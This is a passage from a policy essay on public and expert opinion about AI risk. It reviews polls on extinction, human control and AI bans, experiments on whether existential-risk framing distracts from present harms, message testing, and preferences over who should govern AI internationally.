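Extinction comes last here because the question was about likelihood, whereas the Associated Press and NORC asked about importance. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might not call that a high risk but might still want preventing it to be the government's top priority. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, measured concern instead and found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

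Catastrophe isn't clearly the most widely shared concern. Human control ranks first or ties for first when people say what the government should do, but they may want it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*. He could support human control for either reason, so "human control" may well be one of Critch's conflated terms.

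The parties also agree less about extinction than about control. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. This is an early sign of the polarization that many safety advocates fear, although conservatives haven't turned against AI safety.

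Some aims beyond avoiding catastrophe divide the parties even more. Among Democrats, 66% saw a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 36% among Republicans. But majorities of both parties saw a high risk to jobs. A coalition that wanted to add an economic aim without losing Republicans would therefore do better to promise to protect workers than to reduce inequality.

### How support for a ban depends on the alternative

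The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Also, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People who agreed with these proposals may still prefer something else.

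But when the same voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. When the alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Part of the drop from 82% to 21% may come from the change in wording from "smarter than humans" to "more powerful than today's". The rest probably comes from offering standards as the alternative, since people can agree with a condition on building AI and still think standards are enough to meet it.

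In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Like the June results, this suggests caution about the 69% who endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence in February. Many of them might have preferred strict standards had pollsters offered them. Far-reaching demands seem to have fewer committed supporters than their headline figures imply.

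In an April survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters chose stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China. Republicans were less enthusiastic about regulation than Democrats, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

In June, Congress considered the draft Great American AI Act, which offered audits for catastrophic risk in return for a freeze on state laws. The AI Policy Institute asked voters only about the freeze. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress did and 20% would let them make their own rules indefinitely. More voters might have accepted a freeze if the question had included federal audits in exchange, so a coalition would learn more from a question about the whole trade.

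### Where experts' agreement ends

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. More than half also thought that AI-enabled authoritarian control and worsening inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern, so worries about who gains power and who benefits from AI are common among researchers as well as ethicists.

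Safety leaders disagree even about what they want to prevent. In February 2026, the organizers of a private meeting on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, and estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Some said that if human values survived, they wouldn't count a future run by AI systems as disempowerment, or wouldn't necessarily consider it bad, though others might regard that future as the catastrophe they were working to avoid.

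The safety leaders agreed more about the danger from people. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing human groups from using AI to take over. On average, they leaned slightly toward putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned toward putting in more. The organizers had chosen the attendees and highlighted essays about human takeover, and some respondents may have picked what they considered neglected rather than most dangerous. Still, most of these leaders, who put avoiding catastrophe first, would apparently welcome a coalition that counted AI-enabled coups as catastrophes.

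### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the ethicists' complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

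Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to groups at random. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be.

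The extinction headlines had their expected effect. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
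| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness, 1–10 scale | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance results here are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some would look significant by luck. The 0.42 fall in seriousness is the best evidence for distraction, but it disappeared when they repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

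This should reassure an ethicist who worries that a frightening headline will make readers stop caring about biased hiring systems, but it is less relevant to her main complaint, which is about institutions. Participants read a few headlines once, answered straight away, and could rate one danger highly without giving anything up. A foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with one free afternoon has to choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

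### Messages that make people want to act

People can worry about extinction and still find other reasons to act more compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages across six themes with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last.

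Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI and endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Their method also measures only relative appeal, so a message about extinction could be persuasive and still rank below one about jobs. The result is still a problem for a catastrophe-only campaign that needs a mass following. In the foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. Roughly equal numbers worry about each subject, but messages about jobs and children seem more likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a politician.

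Within the two most popular themes, messages that described a risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or to other people's support. A coalition may therefore gain less than it hopes from advertising how many different groups have joined. But an abstract appeal to consensus is a weak substitute for an endorsement by someone voters already trust. To test the value of an alliance like Sanders and Bannon's, researchers would have to show different voters the same proposal with Sanders's name, Bannon's, or both.

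A longer discussion can change people's minds about extinction risk, at least among those who choose to attend one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise would last or how much came from wanting to please the speakers.

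Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose much less, from 93% to 96%. Nearly everyone had already accepted that goal when the median estimate of the risk was 20 points lower. This suggests that people can share the goal without agreeing on the odds, though they would still need to agree on them to decide how much to give up for it.

### Who should make the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared support for safety with support for different ways of allocating authority. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal favored safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and operated nationally or internationally.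 These features varied independently, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected participants' choices.

Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favored it than one that favored innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). They also preferred governments to companies and international to national rules, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as large. This is some support for a thin goal, since people cared more about what the rules were for than about who made them. But the proposals concerned everyday and military uses of AI, not extinction, and a choice between companies and governments is milder than one about whether a single party should dominate the world.

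National differences matter more for a treaty. In China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and participants in the other five countries preferred international rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose consent a treaty most needs. Parallel surveys in the United States and China have found that people in each country trust their own government most on AI and their rival's least.

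The design of an international body may help. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* reports a survey in which Americans considered American dominance in AI very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance. But when they chose among six kinds of institution to manage powerful systems, they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government. Many people evidently want their country to lead in AI and also want it to be subject to oversight.

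Researchers have only begun to test directly how the terms of an AI treaty affect public support for it. One experiment in six countries, including China and the United States, varied an agreement's subject, type and number of members. In early results, participants most often said they worried about weapons and job losses, but they gave more support to agreements on privacy. If that holds up, negotiators can't assume that people will most support treaties on the subjects that worry them most.

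Arguments for cooperation have had little effect so far. In an experiment reported in the 2019 paper *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages barely changed Americans' views. The exception was a warning about an arms race, which led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Two recent American experiments also failed to increase support for cooperation. One asked participants whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and the other had them decide, as president, whether to strike China first after an AI breakthrough. But they had only 39 and 40 participants, most of whom already supported cooperation.

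### From opinions to commitments

The February poll did not attach trade-offs to its principles, so respondents could favor an off switch without having to accept, for example, more expensive services, slower medical research or a smaller pension from technology shares. Voters might accept those trade-offs, as most accepted the risk of falling behind China, but probably not equally for every principle. Far more people want an off switch than have joined a protest like the one outside Anthropic's office.

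Survey averages also count everyone's opinion equally, however much they care. An actor who expects AI to copy her voice may campaign for years, while most of the 67% who favor sharing the benefits never write a letter. A few investors who stand to lose billions may spend heavily to prevent that sharing. Strong agreement is a rough measure of how much people care, but what they give up for a cause, including their votes, would be a better one. AI ranked low among public problems in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, but the exit poll from November 2026 suggests that it now affects how people vote.

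The largest gap is between survey respondents and the parties who would have to sign an agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg found that participants with high incomes, university degrees and senior jobs favored safety less strongly than others did, but favored government authority more. Most executives and ministers come from that group, and they also have their own interests. In China, people cannot use elections to turn their support into policy, and they may be wary of criticizing official policy in a survey. American voters could make Congress add worker protection or corporate liability to a safety law, but they have no comparable way to add them to a treaty that Beijing must also accept.
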